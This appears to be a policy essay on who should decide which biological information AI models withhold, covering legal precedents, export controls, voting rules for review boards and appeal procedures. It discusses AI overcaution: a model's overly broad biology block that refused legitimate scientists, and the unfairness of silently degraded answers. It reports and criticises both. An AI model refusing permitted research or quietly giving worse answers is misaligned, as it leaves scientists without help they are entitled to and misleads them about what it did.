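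The closest precedent for restricting a dangerous technical method is *United States v. The Progressive*. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out.

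Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that March. He recognised that wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage free speech, but thought that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear annihilation. His reasoning resembles the expected-value argument for caution. In September a Madison newspaper printed another amateur researcher's letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

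The case gives only modest support to a government that wants to suppress a biological method. It shows that a judge may block the publication of technical information when the feared harm is extreme, even if the author assembled it from public sources. But the order was preliminary, it came from a single trial judge, and no appeals court ruled on it. It also depended on a statute with no equivalent in biology. Officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which does not include an answer from a private company's model.

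It is a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while intending or knowing that the person will use it for a violent crime. This law punishes knowing accomplices after the event, so it would rarely apply to a company whose model gave a helpful answer to a stranger.

The First Amendment restrains the government, so a company may refuse to discuss virology without violating anyone's constitutional rights. But officials cannot fully escape this limit by working through companies, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that the government may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on its behalf. Rules that require a company to test its model are probably easier to defend than rules that specify which true statements it must suppress, though requiring it to publish the results can also raise free-speech questions.

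### Export controls and generated answers

American export rules control some technology for producing listed pathogens and toxins. They exclude the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. They also exclude published information, meaning unclassified material available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. A professor therefore needs no licence to email a published virology paper to a colleague in another country.

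It is unclear how these exclusions apply to an AI system's answer. If the model repeats a textbook, the information is already public. If it diagnoses a failed experiment with a listed pathogen, the answer may be new, only one person will read it, and nobody intends to publish it. Many answers fall between these cases because they combine public facts in a way that no single source does. Morland's article did the same, and the government argued that his synthesis was secret even if the individual facts were public.

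Courts have not settled whether an AI model's answer is speech, or whose speech it would be. The user has some right to receive information, and the company chose how to train the model, but no person wrote the words. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licensing for encryption software. An appeals panel held in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. These rulings more clearly help someone who publishes model code than a company whose model writes an answer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

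Verified access, though a safeguard, may increase a company's need for export licences. Export controls exclude published information only if the public can get it freely. A company that gives certain answers only to approved virologists, on condition that they keep the answers confidential, would find it harder to argue that those answers are public.

The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did little to clarify who should decide what biological information is withheld. They restricted foreign nationals' access to entire models because of a cybersecurity concern. Officials lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, and Anthropic's account mentions no court ruling. The episode did show that the government can take a model off the market very quickly without a statute on AI and biology.

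### The unilateralist's curse and its converse

*The Progressive* lost control of its secret when someone else published it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes the general problem. When each of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. In one of the paper's examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of the group think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

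Suppose ten companies each have a model that could supply the same harmful method. Each company decides independently whether to release the method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing it. The probability that all ten withhold it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one company releases it.

If ten reviewers must all approve an item, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless one, they will withhold 65% of harmless items. James Diggans described this danger in the Microsoft study, where the authors cut material until every reviewer was satisfied.

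A voting rule can avoid both results. The table assumes ten independent reviewers, each with a 10% chance of error in either direction.

| Votes needed to release | Harmful items released | Harmless items withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can release) | 65% | Almost none |
| 3 | 7% | Almost none |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 8 | 0.00004% | 7% |
| 10 (anyone can block) | Almost none | 65% |

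The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to release a harmful item than to withhold a harmless one. A reviewer is nine times as likely to vote for release if an item is harmless (90%) as if it is harmful (10%). Each vote for release therefore multiplies the odds that the item is harmless by nine, and each vote against divides them by nine. With *k* votes for release and 10 − *k* against, the combined effect is to multiply the odds by 9²ᵏ⁻¹⁰. Releasing the item is worthwhile if

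*r* × 9²ᵏ⁻¹⁰ > *L*

where *r* is the number of harmless items for each harmful one among those under review, and *L* is how many times worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful refusal.

If harmless and harmful items are equally common and wrongly releasing an item is 1,000 times worse than wrongly withholding one, the board should require seven votes out of ten to release it. If wrongful release is a million times worse, the board should require nine votes, and unanimity is justified only if it is more than about 43 million times worse. If there are 100 harmless items for every harmful one, eight votes are enough even when wrongful release is a million times worse. A board should therefore require more than a simple majority to release potentially catastrophic methods, but it should very rarely give each member a veto. NSABB's 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's bird flu paper would have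 exactly met a two-thirds requirement.

These figures are too optimistic for a real board because its members' errors are not independent. Ten virologists who have read the same flawed trial may all make the same mistake, in which case ten votes are worth little more than one. A board can reduce this problem by choosing members with different expertise and recording their votes before they hear one another's opinions.

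A vote also binds only the companies that agree to it. If one of the ten companies ignores the joint decision, the harmful method still gets out at least 10% of the time. If three do, it gets out at least 27% of the time. An open-weight developer outside the arrangement is the most serious problem because it cannot undo a release.

AI companies can withhold too much from legitimate scientists and still fail to stop attackers. At a cautious company, one team's objection may be enough to block a whole topic, which cuts off many scientists. An attacker who keeps looking may still get the answer, because only one permissive company has to supply it.

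Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to one another's judgments instead of acting on their own. This could mean discussing the evidence, treating widespread disagreement as a sign that they may be wrong, or deferring to a group decision. Companies could do some of this without a regulator, although competition law may limit how far rivals can agree on what to sell. A public body could set the same minimum standard for all of them with less legal risk.

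### Comparing the decision-makers

| Decision-maker | Expertise | Secret threat information | Accountability | Speed | Consistency across companies | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Best on its own model | Sees its users' activity, but relies on officials for intelligence | To owners and customers, with some disclosure duties | Days to weeks | Poor | Sales and competition |
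| Government agency | Depends on funding and recruitment | Best | To elected officials and courts | Usually months, occasionally immediate | Good within one country | Politics and industrial policy |
| User's own institution | Best on the person and project | Little or none | To funders and regulators | Weeks | Poor | Wants the research to go ahead |
| Expert board like NSABB | Broad in biology and security | Available through classified briefings | Weak, because it only advises | Weeks to months | Good if companies follow its advice | Members may work in the field |
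| Independent or international body | Has to be built up | Possible for a national body, difficult for an international one | Depends on its founding law or treaty | Slow at first | Potentially the best | Funders or member states |

Governments and AI companies each lack information that the other has, so either could make a serious mistake by deciding alone. An intelligence agency may know that a laboratory is a front for a weapons programme, but only the company can see that the laboratory's staff have sent a model thousands of questions.

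The obvious American agency to decide what is withheld is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Its researchers tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before and after the June changes. Pannu (2025) asked Congress to give CAISI the authority to define the narrow group of biological AI models that pose risks to society. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI evaluate biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. CAISI would need legal authority to compel a reluctant developer to take part.

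An agency can also be erratic. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes an administration that showed interest in controlling AI risks after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, then met resistance from people aligned with Silicon Valley. The government moved from a voluntary framework on 2 June to export controls on 12 June. A company planning a biology release could not have predicted much from either measure.

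A user's institution knows most about the experiment and is the natural one to vouch for a scientist, but it should not set the limits for everyone. Universities compete for grants and researchers, so a university that set generous limits might gain an advantage over the others. An expert board may give excellent advice, as NSABB could, but have no power to make anyone follow it. The review body that the July 2026 policy created for research grants has more influence, but its remit does not cover AI models.

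International agreement is more realistic for common tests and minimum safeguards than for decisions about individual answers. An international body would have the best chance of dealing with companies in several countries. Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the United States and China both have an interest in managing the biological risks of open-weight models. Panjabi reports that Anthropic's chief executive urged the UN Security Council in the autumn of 2026 to support a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Even with such a ban, someone would have to decide which answers help a weapon-maker. The treaty that already bans biological weapons has no inspectorate, and governments are unlikely to give an international panel their best intelligence.

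### The case for company discretion

Companies can defend on practical grounds their freedom to decide what to withhold. They know what their models can do, and they can measure a classifier's error rate and correct it in weeks. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block about two months after release, whereas the White House took more than 14 months to replace a policy on experiments. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Leaving the decision to companies also lets them try different safeguards, and avoids giving officials control over which scientific facts people may read.

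The main argument against letting a company decide is that it bears only part of the harm from releasing too much or withholding too much. An epidemic would kill people who never used its product, and a delayed vaccine would harm patients who have never heard of the company. Competition could push the company to release too much. When biologists are a small share of its customers, it might also withhold too much, because one frightening headline would hurt its business more than frustrating thousands of scientists.

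Companies also have trouble judging their own work impartially. Some let outside organisations test their models for dangerous biological capabilities. But SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that the companies often decide what the tests cover, and nothing requires them to act on the results.

At least one developer has asked to give up some discretion. In June 2026 Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, made by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. In the same framework, Anthropic (2026) argues that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there is a strong federal law.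 The revenue and spending thresholds spare small companies, which weakens any suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that burden its rivals, but they would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model.

### The case for public authority

Supporters of public authority argue that decisions about catastrophic risk should be made by people whom the public can remove. Inglesby told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks. A government can see secret intelligence, apply one standard to every company, and prevent the least cautious company from deciding for all. Much of the argument's strength comes from the unilateralist's curse, since nine responsible companies cannot stop a tenth from releasing what they withhold.

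Opponents can point to the June export controls, which led Anthropic to cut off everyone, including American users, for more than two weeks. Anthropic's own tests suggested that the alarm was exaggerated, and the company is not neutral about the episode, but the order shows how much disruption a hasty official decision can cause.

A government also has its own interests. It may favour its country's leading companies, restrict foreign scientists for diplomatic reasons, or use the fear of bioweapons to suppress embarrassing research. Courts provide some protection, but a lawsuit can take years. These risks are good reasons to limit what officials can decide and to make them explain their decisions, but weaker reasons to deny them any power to stop a release that careful testing has found to be dangerous.

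### The case for a shared arrangement

Withholding information involves several decisions that require different knowledge. A public body is best placed to define the few capabilities that no company should offer without restrictions, because that judgment concerns the whole population and may depend on secret intelligence. Independent testers can then determine whether a model has those capabilities. The company can design the classifier, since it knows how the model behaves, and the user's institution can confirm who the user is and what project they are working on. An independent panel should hear appeals, because everyone else has a stake in the original decision.

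This division also fits American law better than a list of forbidden answers would. The public body would specify capabilities and tests and leave the wording of answers to the company. A court could still object, but the government would be regulating a product's dangerous abilities more than suppressing particular statements.

Shared responsibility can leave no one accountable. After a disaster, the company could blame the tests, the testers could blame the public body, and the public body could blame the company's classifier. Each decision therefore needs one named owner. Five organisations may also move more slowly than one, so the company should be able to impose an emergency restriction immediately, as long as it expires after a short period unless the public body confirms it.

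Developers may also be reluctant to invite testers who could find evidence for a future lawsuit. SecureBio proposes liability protection for developers that submit their models for testing and address the risks identified. The federal government could require independent biological testing of any model it buys or deploys, which would give developers a strong incentive to have their models tested without a general licensing system. Liability protection needs narrow limits, however, and a company should lose it if it learns of a serious danger after passing a test and does nothing.

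This shared arrangement is the most convincing of the three, provided that the public body's list stays short. If the list grew to cover most of virology, every company would have to repeat the mistakes of Fable 5's original block. When company policies differ, a scientist wrongly refused by one company can try another. The common minimum should therefore cover only potentially catastrophic capabilities, and companies should be free to set their own policies on everything else.

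### What a fair procedure would need

If an AI system refuses on biosecurity grounds to help a hospital laboratory with a diagnostic test, the laboratory should be able to read the criteria behind the refusal. The system's developer could publish the categories it restricts, with harmless examples of what is and isn't restricted, and keep the details that would help an attacker in a confidential annex. California already applies a similar principle to safety documents. A developer that redacts one for public safety or another permitted reason must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

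The laboratory also needs a reason for this refusal. The notice could name the restricted category, state whether a weaker model supplied an answer, and explain how to apply for verified access. It should not identify the words that triggered the classifier, because an attacker could use them to rewrite the request. Silently giving a worse answer would be unfair even if the restriction were justified, since the laboratory might rely on the answer and would not know to appeal.

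An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and who knows enough biology to judge the work. Ten working days would be a reasonable deadline for an ordinary request, but an outbreak would require an answer the same day. If the company upheld its refusal, the laboratory could go to the independent panel. The panel could hear sensitive evidence in private and vote by a rule suited to the possible harm. Its decisions should also lead to changes in the classifier, so that the next hospital does not have to make the same appeal.

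Appeals will miss people who give up or switch to another model, so outside auditors should draw their own samples of blocked and allowed requests. They need to measure false positives and false negatives, and check that the safeguards cover all the traffic they should. Auditors should choose the scope of the audit, publish the main findings and state whether the company fixed earlier problems. To reduce the conflict of interest, a public office could choose the auditors and recover the cost from the industry. The New York State Senate's bill already charges large developers part of the cost of the office that oversees them.

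Every restriction should also have a review date. Six months would be a sensible maximum, matching how often Anthropic proposes that developers publish risk reports. The restriction would lapse if the company could not show that it still prevented a credible harm. The review should happen sooner if a new open-weight model provides the withheld information or if a high proportion of appeals succeed.

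Some events should instead lead to tighter restrictions, and agreeing in advance on which ones helps. Panjabi recalls that in 2023 H5N1 killed a girl in a Cambodian village and infected her father. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and local hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases.

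Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI. He thinks models should be independently tested before deployment if there is evidence that a person without advanced expertise used AI to overcome an experimental problem that previously required expert judgment. Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work would call for wider screening by DNA companies and automated laboratories. Each trigger should also specify who must act and how soon.
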